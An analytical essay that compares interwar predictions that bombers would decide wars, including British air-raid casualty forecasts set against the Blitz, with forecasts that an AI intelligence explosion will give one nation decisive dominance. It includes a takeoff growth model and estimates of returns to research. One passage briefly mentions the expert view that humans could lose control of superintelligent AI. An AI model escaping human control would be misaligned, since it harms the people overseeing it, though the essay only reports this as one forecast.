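# What interwar predictions about bombers suggest about forecasting decisive AI capabilities

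## Claims that a new technology would decide wars: the bomber and advanced AI

Strategic bombing is air attack on an enemy's cities, industry or population, meant to win a war without first defeating the enemy's army. Between the two world wars, many soldiers, politicians and writers in Europe and the United States expected it to decide the next major war, perhaps within weeks, and believed that no defence could prevent it. Some people now make a similar forecast about artificial intelligence (AI). They expect AI to improve very fast once it can do AI research, and whoever first builds the most advanced systems to be able to dominate everyone else. The technologies have little in common, but both forecasts predict a political outcome from a technical trend, and the war of 1939–1945 showed how the forecast about bombers turned out.

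### Why the trench deadlock made bombing attractive

For most of the First World War, the armies on the Western Front faced each other from trenches that neither side could break through without unacceptable losses. In *The Command of the Air*, the Italian officer Giulio Douhet (1921) explained the deadlock with a simple calculation. Suppose one soldier defends a trench behind barbed wire, and attackers must spend one minute on open ground to reach him. If both sides carry muskets that fire once a minute, two attackers are enough, because the defender can hit only one. If both sides carry rifles that fire thirty times a minute, the attack needs thirty-one men. Better firearms therefore helped the defender, and war between well-armed nations slowly exhausted both sides.

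The aeroplane seemed to shift the advantage to the attacker. Douhet argued that if an enemy air force of strength X can reach twenty targets, a defender who wants to match it everywhere must station a force of strength X at each target, and so needs twenty times as many aircraft as the attacker. He concluded that the only practical defence was to destroy the enemy's air force before it could strike. His calculation assumes that the defender has no warning of where a raid is going, since with warning one force can cover several targets. Meilinger (1997), in *The Paths of Heaven*, notes that Douhet was writing before radar.

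Aircraft were also improving quickly, which encouraged people to extrapolate. In *Air Power and Warfare* (2019), a monograph for the U.S. Army War College, the historian Tami Davis Biddle describes the warplanes of 1914 as primitive machines of wire and twine; by 1918 there were large four-engine bombers. Bombers could still do little, though. The French Farman F.50, among the most advanced Allied bombers of 1918, carried about 700 pounds of bombs and had a range of 260 miles, according to *Strategic Airpower 101*, an essay in the online history series *Collections*. But German aircraft had bombed London in 1917, and that was enough to persuade Jan Smuts, the general whom the British war cabinet asked to review air policy. In his report, which the dissertation *The Pre-History of Royal Air Force Area Bombing, 1917-1942* reprints, he wrote that there was "absolutely no limit to the scale"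 of independent air war. Britain made the Royal Air Force (RAF) a separate service in 1918.

Biddle thinks part of the premise was already out of date. By 1917 and 1918 armies had begun to learn how to attack successfully again by combining their different arms, but many writers were so affected by trench warfare that they still thought offensives on land could not succeed. Many also believed that Germany's weary population had given way while its army was undefeated, which made civilian morale look like the weak point of a modern state.

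### What the advocates of bombing claimed

Douhet wanted an air force to win "command of the air", which meant stopping the enemy from flying, and then to attack cities with explosives, incendiaries and poison gas together. His targets included factories, transport, important buildings and residential districts. Meilinger counts five target systems in Douhet's work and ranks the will of the people as the most important. Douhet expected the people's will to break quickly. He wrote that an infantry regiment might resist after losing two-thirds of its men, but factory workers would scatter once they saw a single machine shop destroyed. According to *Collections*, by 1928 he was predicting that 300 tons of bombs on civilian centres could end a war in a month. He considered such bombing more humane than trench warfare because the war would end sooner.

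Hugh Trenchard, who led the RAF through the 1920s, claimed less for bombing than his reputation suggests. In a memorandum of May 1928, he wrote that he did not wish to imply that "the Air by itself can finish the war" against a major power. He expected it to add to the pressure from naval blockade and defeat on land. He wanted bombers to bypass the enemy's air force and hit munitions works, docks and railways. He reasoned that a day's raids on airfields might destroy 50 aircraft, while a modern industrial state would build 100 in the same day. He expected much of the benefit to be psychological, and cited one town in the First World War that had only seven small raids but 107 alarms, each of which stopped work for the day.

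Historians disagree about whether Trenchard was in effect proposing to bomb civilians. He called it illegitimate to bomb a city indiscriminately solely to terrorize it, but he thought it lawful to frighten munition workers away from work. Meilinger holds that he never advocated attacks on the population as such. *The Pre-History of Royal Air Force Area Bombing* traces the RAF's later destruction of German cities to his outlook, and an RAF staff exercise of March 1933 gives that view some support. The exercise's plan for a hypothetical war against France, Belgium and the Netherlands assigned 60% of the bombs to Paris. Apart from the aircraft industry there, the plan treated material damage as secondary to "moral pressure" on civilians.

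Billy Mitchell, who commanded the American air units in France during the First World War, shared Douhet's contempt for anti-aircraft guns but expected great battles between air forces. He suggested that if an enemy refused to fight in the air, bombing something it had to defend could draw it up. He wanted to target factories, transport, farmland, ports and shipping, and "not so much the people themselves", though he was not consistent about this. Biddle regards him as more an enthusiast than a true theorist.

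In the 1930s, the Air Corps Tactical School, which taught the US Army's air officers, developed the most specific of these theories. According to this theory, called the industrial web, destroying a few vital industries would make a whole war economy collapse. William Sherman, an American officer, had published an early version in 1926. Donald Wilson, who took over the school's air force course in 1933, knew from a civilian railroad job that losing a few links could disrupt an entire network. The instructors later found an example in American industry, where a shortage of a specialised spring for adjustable propellers, made by a single firm, held up a large part of the country's aircraft production. Another instructor, Muir Fairchild, taught that bombing civilians directly was unethical and less effective than attacking such weak points, according to *Vital and Vulnerable*, a chapter on his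 lectures. Hitting small targets required daylight, and the school trusted bombers in close formation to protect themselves with their own guns.

The bombing theorists disagreed substantially over targets. Douhet wanted to attack the population's will directly, Trenchard wanted to attack it by bombing the places where people worked, and the Tactical School wanted to attack production. Mitchell wavered between targets. But even the Tactical School's Fairchild expected economic paralysis to weaken the enemy's will as well as his means to fight, so all of these doctrines depended on some assumption about how civilians would behave.

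In Britain the public knew these ideas mainly as the knock-out blow, a sudden mass air attack that could force a country out of a war in days or weeks. Holman (2009), in *The Next War in the Air*, finds that the idea arose among a few writers during the First World War, became a consensus in the 1920s, and was almost an orthodoxy by the 1930s, accepted by pacifists and militarists alike. Stanley Baldwin gave it its slogan in 1932, when he told Parliament that the bomber would always get through, and the Air Staff, the RAF's senior planning body, produced official casualty estimates for such an attack. The officers behind the 1933 exercise also warned that a persistent attack on London might leave Britain unable to continue the war. Such claims went well beyond Trenchard's memorandum, and not every airman believed in the knock-out blow.

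### The forecast about AI

Writers on AI use the word superintelligence for systems that surpass the best human minds in every field. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which might take months in a fast takeoff or decades in a slow one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects expert statements on takeoff speed. One is from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a few months could separate "roughly human-level AI systems and substantially superhuman AI systems".

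People usually expect such speed because they expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI research, so that progress keeps accelerating. In Amadori and colleagues' account, the number and ability of human experts limit the pace of research until AI does most of the work. After that, each improved system is better at producing the next. AI might even ease shortages of computing power by speeding up chip design and production. On this view, a small early lead keeps growing. Even a rival who stays six months behind faces a widening gap in ability if each six months brings more progress than the last.

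A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors write that the only nation with superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs".

Amadori and colleagues call this set of expectations the dominance doctrine, and it is only one of several expert views. Others expect people to lose control of superintelligent AI, or expect AI to take over much human work without upsetting the economic and military order. Many hedge between these positions. The dominance doctrine also depends on the owners of a superintelligent system being able to make it do what they want. This condition had no counterpart in 1930s predictions about bombers, because crews controlled their aircraft.

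### Four claims that both forecasts need

*Strategic Airpower 101* treats Douhet's theory as a chain of assumptions, all of which had to be true: that defenders could not intercept bombers, that crews could find and hit their targets, that they could carry enough bombs, and that the bombing would break morale. Add the question of time, and the chain fits the AI forecast as well. Each forecast then needs four claims:

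1. The capability will reach a stated scale by a stated date.
2. Defences will not stop it.
3. The harm it can do will make an opponent give in.
4. All this will happen before the opponent adapts.

Douhet was unusually explicit about scale. He assumed that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary or gas would destroy everything within 25 metres. A circle 500 metres across has a hundred times that area, so destroying it would take 10 tons, plus another 10 tons for the metal casings. Ten aircraft carrying two tons each could deliver the load. A force of 1,000 bombers would make up 100 such squadrons, and if half of them flew each day, they could destroy 50 city centres a day.

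Douhet's calculation uses a conversion factor, a number that converts capability into effect. It also assumes that every bomb hits its target and that the areas destroyed neither overlap nor leave gaps. Even by his own factor, the 300 tons that he later thought sufficient to end a war would wreck only about three square kilometres. His forecast of surrender thus rested much less on physical destruction than on a guess about how people would react to it. For AI, the stated level of capability is superintelligence, and some proponents of the dominance doctrine gave dates as early as 2026 to 2029. The equivalent conversion factor would have to convert an amount of machine intelligence into an amount of military or economic power.

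Douhet dismissed anti-aircraft defences, comparing gunners to a man on a bicycle chasing a homing pigeon. The forecast that AI will decide wars faces a harder obstacle, because several of the states in question have nuclear weapons and could retaliate. Its proponents answer that advanced AI could disable an enemy's retaliatory forces through cyberattack or build enough interceptors to stop the missiles. Aschenbrenner writes that the advantage from advanced AI would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

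Biddle borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between brute force, which gets its result without the opponent's cooperation, as when an army occupies a country, and coercion, which works only if the opponent chooses to yield. Bombers cannot occupy ground, so the bomber forecast depended on coercion, and there was little evidence that bombing would make a country yield. British leaders thought the public had panicked during the German raids of 1917, but Biddle's reading of the primary sources is that people were indignant and wanted better defences and retaliation. Some versions of the AI forecast also depend on coercion. Aschenbrenner, for example, imagines the United States offering China a deal once China can see that it will lose. In other versions, the leader in AI simply disarms its rivals. These versions don't have to predict the enemy's morale, but they assume a far more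 capable technology.

The last claim is that opponents would have no time for countermeasures, meaning anything they do to stop, weaken or survive a new capability. The knock-out blow was frightening because it would leave no such time. In Holman's summary of the theory, Britain would be out of the war before it could fully realise its military potential. A writer for the U.S. Naval Institute agreed in 1936 that defenders could not wholly prevent air raids, but expected nations to respond by putting vital resources underground, spreading out their industry, improving their guns and training civilians to take shelter. In the AI forecast, the intelligence explosion denies rivals the time to respond. If takeoff lasts ten years instead of ten months, they have time to copy, steal, defend or make alliances.

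Suppose that each of the four claims is 80% likely, given that the ones before it are true. The probability that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so a person can find every step convincing and still have reason to think the whole forecast is more likely wrong than right. Someone who instead judges each claim in isolation and then multiplies may get a figure that is too low, because surrender is more likely if huge bomber fleets reach their targets unhindered.

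The 41% also covers only one route to victory, and there may be several. On these numbers, there is a 64% chance that the bombers exist and get through. They might then win through panic in the cities, as Douhet expected, or through industrial collapse, as the Tactical School expected. If each route has a 64% chance from that point and the two are independent, at least one works 87% of the time, and the overall probability rises from 41% to about 56%. An AI leader might likewise win through cyberattack, new weapons or industrial output. Extra routes help much less when they depend on the same step, as panic and industrial collapse both depend on the bombers getting past enemy fighters.

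## How British planners forecast air-raid casualties, and where the numbers went wrong

Douhet assumed how much ground a given weight of bombs would destroy, but Britain's Air Staff could draw on casualty counts from the German bombing of London in the First World War. *The Expected Attack*, the first chapter of Titmuss's official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), describes how officials turned that record into a forecast. They multiplied the tons of bombs that an enemy could drop in a day by the number of days the attack would last and by the number of people each ton would kill or injure. The Air Staff supplied the tonnage and the original casualty rate. Civil departments, which were in no position to dispute these figures, used them to work out how many hospital beds, ambulances and graves they would need. The experts who produced the estimates knew how speculative they were,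 but the people who had to use them came to treat them as almost beyond question.

### Where fifty casualties per ton came from

German aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on the British Isles during the First World War and caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 per ton. The rate was higher in London, where the Air Staff calculated 52 casualties per ton for the sixteen night aeroplane raids of 1917 and 1918, and 121 for the two day raids. In 1924 it settled on 50 per ton for densely populated areas such as London, and assumed that a third would die.

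A London figure was a reasonable choice for a forecast about London. Planners could even have justified a higher one, since the 1924 estimate assumed that three-quarters of the bombs would fall by day. But the figure rested on little evidence. In his next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss shows that the rate of 52 casualties per ton came from dividing 1,088 casualties by 21 tons of bombs. A later official history of the air war put the weight at about 24.5 tons, which lowers the rate to 45. The count also included 130 casualties from British anti-aircraft shells and 28 from a rush to a shelter in the East End. Without those, the rate is about 38. One disaster at a printing works accounted for another 123 casualties. Titmuss adds that two raids produced more than 40% of the casualties, but those raids also dropped about a third of the bombs, so the sample was small but not obviously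 biased.

Londoners in 1917 were also new to being bombed. *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) describes the day raid of 13 June 1917, which killed 162 people, including 18 children at one school in Poplar. The city then had no warning system that gave people time to reach shelter.

Titmuss objects more fundamentally to using any fixed rate of casualties per ton. As people left the city, died or went to hospitals elsewhere, each further ton would fall on fewer people, so the rate would drop within days of a heavy attack. Officials nevertheless multiplied every new tonnage estimate by 50. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where that number came from.

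The Spanish Civil War seemed to confirm the planners' forecasts. In March 1938, 42 tons of bombs on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, 1,000 of them deaths. The Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department, which planned civil defence, took this as 72 casualties per ton. It had no breakdown of the injuries, so it divided them equally between serious and slight, which gave 24 deaths, 24 serious injuries and 24 slight injuries per ton. It used these proportions to decide how many first-aid posts and rescue parties Britain needed.

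About six months after adopting the new rate, the Home Office received figures for almost the whole war in Barcelona. They showed 730 tons of bombs and 17.2 casualties per ton. If both sets of figures are right, the raids outside March 1938 caused about 14 casualties per ton, and the department had generalised from a few unusually deadly days. The rate of 17.2 was close to what British cities later experienced. Titmuss could not establish whether all the planners concerned saw it.

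Critics of the government reached similar numbers. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had watched air raids in Spain and thought the official precautions inadequate. In *A.R.P*, Haldane (1938) calculated 12 deaths per ton from the aeroplane raids on England in 1917–18 and 32 from the March raids on Barcelona, and took 20 as "rather a low figure" for modern aircraft. The official rate of 50 casualties per ton implied about 17 deaths. Haldane was not given to exaggeration. He dismissed a claim that one gas bomb in Piccadilly Circus would kill everyone between the Thames and Regent's Park, and pointed out that an escape of 11 tons of poison gas in Hamburg in 1928 had killed ten people. But his agreement with the government was weak confirmation, because he relied on much the same raids and had served on a Cabinet committee on air defence from 1924.

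### How the expected weight of attack grew

Planners kept the casualty rate at 50 per ton until 1938, while the tonnage they expected kept rising. German aircraft dropped three tons of bombs on London in the worst raid of the First World War. The later estimates were as follows.

| Date of estimate | Expected weight of bombs |
|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day on London, indefinitely |
| 1924 | 100 tons in the first 24 hours, 75 in the next 24, then 50 a day |
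| 1934 | Up to 150 tons a day in the first few weeks |
| 1937 | 644 tons a day by April 1939, and perhaps 3,500 in the first 24 hours |
| March 1939 | 700 tons a day for the first fortnight |

Even the 1924 estimate implied 1,575 tons of bombs over thirty days, or 78,750 casualties at 50 per ton. That matches the planners' prediction of nearly 80,000 casualties in London in the first month, according to *Strategy Without Slide-Rule*, a book review on Holman's blog, Airminded.

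The estimate jumped in 1937 because Germany was rearming so quickly. The Air Staff expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, able to drop 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for bombers that Germany would send against France, which left 1,500 tons. Further deductions for British fighters, ground defences and counter-attacks, bad weather, and forced landings and other losses reduced this to 644 tons. These later deductions removed 57% of the load aimed at Britain, so the Air Staff did not assume that defence was useless. Its figure of 3,500 tons for the first day was less careful. Titmuss reports that this figure was an allowance for the Germans' supposed love of the colossal, and it exceeded the 2,250 tons that the Air Staff thought the entire German bomber force could drop in a day.

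### The 1937 forecast and the outcome

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British defence planning, considered whether to compensate civilians for death and injury in air raids. It assumed that an attack would last sixty days and might kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. At 50 casualties per ton, 1.8 million casualties require 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day, a little less than the Air Staff's 644. The calculation was therefore roughly:

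600 tons a day × 60 days × 50 casualties per ton = 1,800,000 casualties

This covered high explosive alone. Many officials thought that gas and incendiary bombs might add to the total.

Other departments made similar calculations. The Ministry of Health estimated that between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds would be needed, depending on how long patients stayed. The Home Office estimated that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered mass burials in lime instead. A committee on property damage extrapolated from the First World War, when raids had caused £14,250 of damage per ton of bombs overall, but £35,000 per ton in the year to May 1918. The committee used the higher figure and concluded that Britain might suffer £550 million of damage in three weeks, about 5% of the value of all the country's buildings and their contents.

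In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss puts the British civilian toll for the whole war at about 60,000 deaths, 86,000 serious injuries and 149,000 slight ones. The deaths over almost six years were a tenth of what the committee had forecast for two months. In large cities, a ton of high explosive dropped at night caused between 15 and 20 casualties, four or five of them deaths. Even the worst day of the war brought fewer casualties than the Air Staff's 1924 estimate of daily losses, which it had described as conservative.

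The assumptions of 1938 and 1939 were further off. In Airminded's *The expected holocaust*, Holman applies the Barcelona casualty rate to 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day and 700 tons on each later day. This gives 168,000 people killed or seriously injured on the first day and more than two million in two months, roughly ten times the toll of the entire war. Holman acknowledges that this is the most pessimistic casualty rate and that the planners may not have expected 700 tons a day to continue for so long.

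### How much each error mattered

The 1937 forecast has only three inputs, so each can be corrected separately. The table below uses 17.5 casualties per ton, the middle of Titmuss's range for large cities. It uses 190 tons a day, which is the average if all the bombs dropped in 1940 fell in the second half of the year. *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*, an appendix to Titmuss's history, puts the 1940 total at about 34,870 tons. The daily rate in the worst weeks was probably higher. For the number of days, the table uses the 76 nights from September to November 1940 when the Germans bombed London with only one night's break.

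| Input corrected | Tons a day | Days | Casualties per ton | Total casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 60 | 50 | 1,800,000 |
| Casualties per ton | 600 | 60 | 17.5 | 630,000 |
| Tons a day | 190 | 60 | 50 | 570,000 |
| Days | 600 | 76 | 50 | 2,280,000 |
| All three | 190 | 76 | 17.5 | 253,000 |

The planners' estimates of the casualty rate and the daily tonnage were each about three times too high. Neither error looks absurd by itself, but multiplied together they made the forecast about nine times too high. The planners also underestimated how long the attack would last, which pushed the forecast in the other direction.

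*Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*, another of Titmuss's appendices, records roughly 108,000 casualties for the whole of 1940. Even with all three inputs corrected, the forecast total is more than twice that. Much of the remaining error comes from where the bombs fell. By December 1941, about 57,000 tons had fallen on the United Kingdom, well above the 36,000 that the forecast implied. But the Germans took 28 months to drop them, and only about 8,200 tons landed in the London region. Those bombs made up 14% of the weight but caused 46% of the deaths. Across the country, the bombs of 1940 and 1941 caused only about three casualties per ton.

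A casualty rate measured in London applies only to bombs that land in London or somewhere equally crowded. Even within the London region, the rate in early 1941 was about 20 casualties per ton of bombs where more than forty people lived on an acre, and about 3 where fewer than five did. The planners had expected bombs to land close together on chosen targets. By 1939 the Air Ministry assumed that 27 aircraft flying at 20,000 feet could drop 40 tons into a square a quarter of a mile wide.

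These comparisons depend on uncertain tonnages. Before September 1941, officials mostly estimated the weight of bombs from the number of German flights and an assumed load for each aircraft. Germany's own claims for seven heavy raids were 2.7 times higher than these estimates. If those claims were accurate, each ton caused even fewer casualties than Titmuss thought, and the British forecast of 50 casualties per ton was even less accurate.

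### The forecast of mass panic

Planners also had to guess how survivors would behave. In 1924 the first committee on air-raid precautions expected the effect on morale to be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical effect. Titmuss went through thousands of government papers and found little evidence that this fear rested on more than instinct. The fear came partly from reports that as many as 300,000 Londoners had sheltered in Underground stations on one night in 1918, but taking shelter during an air raid is not necessarily a sign of panic. Churchill told Parliament in 1934 that continuous bombing would drive at least three or four million people out of London. In 1937 and 1938, officials discussed using 17,000 regular troops and 20,000 reserve constables to control the exodus and prevent panic at stations.

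In October 1938, eighteen psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss calculates that on the government's figures this meant three to four million cases of acute panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months. In *Argument of Strain*, Titmuss attributes the mistake partly to the psychiatrists' reliance on evidence from First World War soldiers, sometimes only those who had broken down. They expected civilians to do worse because civilians had no uniform, discipline or military unit to support them.

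Some evidence already pointed against this view. Haldane had expected panic in Madrid, but during his first raid there he saw people leaning out of their windows to watch. In a village elsewhere in Spain, however, he joined people running into the countryside. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the Ministry of Health that the civil war had brought no marked increase in acute mental illness.

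When the heavy raids came, fewer patients with neurotic illnesses attended British hospitals and clinics than before. The suicide rate among women in 1941 was a fifth below its pre-war average. Workers whose homes became permanently uninhabitable missed an average of only about six days of work. In several cities, thousands of people walked into the country each night to sleep. This worried the authorities, but unless their homes were seriously damaged, these people missed no more work than those who stayed. Titmuss also found that at most about one in seven people in central London spent the night in an Underground station or public shelter. Greater London's population fell by 914,000 in the year to mid-1941, partly because some people moved with their jobs. It had fallen by 1,444,000 between mid-1939 and the end of that September, before the bombing began.

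But clinic attendance is a poor measure of distress. According to the magazine *The Psychologist*, the social researcher Tom Harrisson argued in 1941 that doctors were missing an epidemic of illness because traumatised people stayed in bed and were ashamed to seek help. Several psychiatrists disagreed, but one at Guy's Hospital in London did see more patients with physical symptoms he could not explain. In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, Durodie, Jones and colleagues find little evidence that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably, but they leave open whether stress-related physical disorders did. Croft (2016) argues that official ideas about normal and abnormal reactions helped create the belief that the war had caused few psychological disorders.

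The amount of hidden suffering therefore remains uncertain. But the specialists had predicted millions of cases of acute panic, which would have been much more visible because they would have emptied the factories. In fact, people kept going to work.

### The homeless people nobody had planned for

The planners expected far too many deaths and far too few homeless survivors. Titmuss calculates that for every civilian who died, the bombing drove 35 others from their homes. In large cities, a ton of high explosive typically destroyed ten houses or damaged them beyond repair, made another 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged 80 more. It left 35 people homeless permanently and 80 temporarily. By June 1941, about 2.25 million people had lost their homes at least temporarily.

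A government committee forecast that in the first year of a major war, bombing might destroy at least 500,000 houses and substantially damage another one to two million. The forecast for destruction was too high, since Britain had lost only about 175,000 houses beyond repair by May 1944. More than three million others had been damaged, although that count includes some houses more than once. Titmuss concludes that each ton of bombs did more damage to housing than the planners had expected. The planners had also given little thought to where the displaced occupants would live.

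Local poor-law authorities, which looked after the destitute, were responsible for helping people who had lost their homes. They set up rest centres, mostly in schools, for stays of a few hours. The attack on London began on 7 September 1940, and nineteen days later 25,000 people were living in these centres. In *The Challenge of London's Homeless*, Titmuss describes one school in Stepney where 200 to 300 people shared ten pails and coal scuttles as lavatories. The public was very angry, but he found no signs of panic. When local leaders in West Ham demanded evacuation, the Minister of Health offered transport to everyone who wanted to leave Silvertown, a bombed district hemmed in by docks and rivers, and about 2,900 people accepted.

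About a third of the people in the rest centres had left home because of an actual or suspected unexploded bomb. In 1934 the Air Staff had suggested that delayed-action bombs might make up as much as half of the high explosive. In fact, between 5% and 10% of bombs failed to explode on landing. Even so, more than 3,000 were awaiting disposal in the London region by late November 1940. The Air Staff's estimate was far too high, but officials could not use it to predict how much disruption each bomb would cause.

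Forecasts based on better data could also overlook homelessness. In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood used new data on the effects of bombs to predict what 500 bombers would do to a typical English town, and chose Coventry as their example. A government publication later claimed that the raid on Coventry had confirmed their forecast exactly. Titmuss objects that the Germans dropped only half as many bombs as the forecast assumed, and that Bernal and Garwood did not mention homeless people.

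### Whether the planners were right to assume the worst

Titmuss defends the planners, arguing that they had a duty to prepare for the worst. They could not have known that Germany would wait until September 1940 to launch mass attacks on London. By then Britain had built shelters and moved many children to the countryside. These precautions reduced casualties. In several South London boroughs in December 1940, only about half the people with a shelter close by used it. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that full use would have halved the deaths and serious injuries among people exposed to 250-kilogram bombs, a common type.

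A surprise attack in 1939 might therefore have caused more casualties per ton than the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of 1940–41. The ministry found that day raids caused about 50% more casualties per ton than night raids, which would raise the rate in large cities from 15–20 to roughly 22–30. Fewer shelters and more crowded streets would have raised it further. Holman writes in the discussion below his Airminded post that such an attack "could have been a lot uglier than the Blitz", partly because cities coped better after they had been through a few raids. But he doubts the attack would have forced Britain out of the war, and notes that Germany lacked the forces to carry one out and was more concerned with defeating Poland.

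The precautions therefore explain part of the gap between the forecast of 50 casualties per ton and the actual rate. Titmuss also blames uncritical use of the 1917–18 figures, exaggerated ideas of German air strength and a lack of research into high-explosive bombs. The government had studied defence against gas for years but had been unwilling to pay for similar research on explosives, so the planners had few experimental results to check their forecast against.

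Assuming the worst also had drawbacks. It led officials to prepare for mass death and panic when they had made little provision for survivors who needed somewhere to sleep. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. For nearly five months after the war began, the Treasury refused to let the ministry lend blankets to rest centres because some would go to local residents, whom local authorities were supposed to pay for.

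## Forecasts of how fast AI will improve itself

In the British casualty forecast, mistakenly tripling one conversion factor tripled the predicted casualties. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion also use conversion factors, but they feed each result back into the calculation, so a small error in one factor grows with each round.

### The takeoff model

Developers improve AI by using more computing power and better software, which here includes algorithms, training methods and data. New chip factories and power stations take years to build, so the argument for a takeoff within months is mainly about software. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that feedback from AI doing AI research could overcome diminishing returns, the tendency of each further improvement to take more work than the last.

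A standard model of research puts both forces into one equation. Leaving out a constant, it is:

growth rate of A = E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the software's ability. Researchers often measure it as efficiency, so software that reaches the same performance with half the computation is twice as good. E is the research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to extra effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only about 52%, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of ability cuts the growth rate by about 29%.

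While people do the research, effort depends on hiring. Suppose AI then takes over all the research, and effort E is proportional to the AI's ability A, so that AI twice as good supplies twice as much effort. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and each doubling of ability takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last, so even an endless series of doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6 instead, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, and progress keeps slowing. The table gives the total time in each case if the first doubling takes three months.

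| Improvement in ability | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ equal to β | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 8 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| About 1,000 times | 22 months | 30 months | 42 months |
| About 1 million times | 34 months | 60 months | 125 months |
| Unlimited | 45 months | Never | Never |

No real system can become infinitely capable, so the equation must fail before the 45 months are up. The model leaves out the minimum amount of computation that any task requires. Its useful prediction is that progress accelerates until it nears such limits.

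Even if progress accelerates, a millionfold improvement takes almost three years in the favourable case. For it to take six months, the first doubling would have to take about 16 days. A forecast of takeoff within months therefore requires λ to be larger than β, and either a fast start or much higher returns to research.

The first row of the table matters most for detecting an explosion early. After three doublings, the accelerating case is less than six weeks ahead of the slowing one, and measurements of AI ability are too rough to tell them apart reliably. The gap grows to more than seven years after twenty doublings.

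### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Forecasters rarely estimate λ and β separately. They usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call r. If software has been improving at a steady rate, growing effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, and the equation then gives:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

The two cases above have r = 1.2 and r = 0.83. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought shows simulated paths that rise steeply within five to eight months of full automation when r is above 1, but rise slowly and taper off when r is below 1.

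Davidson also explains that forecasters can get r wrong because some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, a new neural network design saves 10% of the computation in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. In the past, companies discovered such designs and then trained much bigger models with them, so the measured gain in efficiency came partly from the extra computing power. During a software explosion, computing power would hardly grow, so the same discovery would raise efficiency less.

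How much this matters depends on how companies measure their progress. In Davidson's example, a company uses 10^25 arithmetic operations to train its best model in 2025 and three times as many in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so efficiency seems to have risen by a factor of 3.3. A fairer test would apply the 2026 methods to a run of the 2025 size, which in this example gives a factor of 2.5. Davidson expects the real bias to be small because companies probably make such comparisons every few months, and their training runs grow only a little in that time.

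His example still shows that a modest bias can reverse the forecast when r is near the threshold of 1. Growth rates are logarithms of these multiples, so replacing 3.3 with 2.5 cuts the growth rate by about a quarter. An estimated r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, and the forecast would change from an intelligence explosion to slowing progress. The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence for either outcome.

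Public experiments give a very different growth rate from the one people in the industry talk about. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

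Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year inside AI companies. With the same growth in research inputs, that figure would make r 3.6 times as large as Patel and Han's result implies. Both figures could be accurate, because companies keep their best methods secret and Patel and Han covered only the first stage of training. But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a millionth as many as the 2025 run in Davidson's example. Some of the gain they found from data came from collecting more of the web, which better algorithms cannot replace, and some came from better filtering, which AI could plausibly take over.

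The denominator is also uncertain, because research inputs include both people and the computing power they use for experiments, and a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each. Eth and Davidson think the evidence favours an explosion, but nobody outside the companies has the data to settle whether r is above 1. Davidson therefore asks the companies to publish comparisons at a fixed scale.

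### The dispute over computing power

In the past, AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time. In a software explosion, only research labour would multiply. The main dispute about the model is whether increasing labour alone can produce as much progress as increasing both.

Suppose research effort equals labour^0.7 × computing power^0.3. If computing power stays fixed, a λ of 0.6 effectively falls to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. That is below a β of 0.5, so each doubling takes about 6% longer than the last and the explosion dies out. AI might partly escape this limit by making software more efficient, which would let the same chips run more experiments.

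Economists with the strictest view of bottlenecks think the scarcer input sets the pace almost by itself. Davidson thinks recent experience rules this out. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he responds to evidence from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. He estimates that the speed-up so far is about twofold and attributes it to extra research labour, since the growth of computing power had not accelerated.

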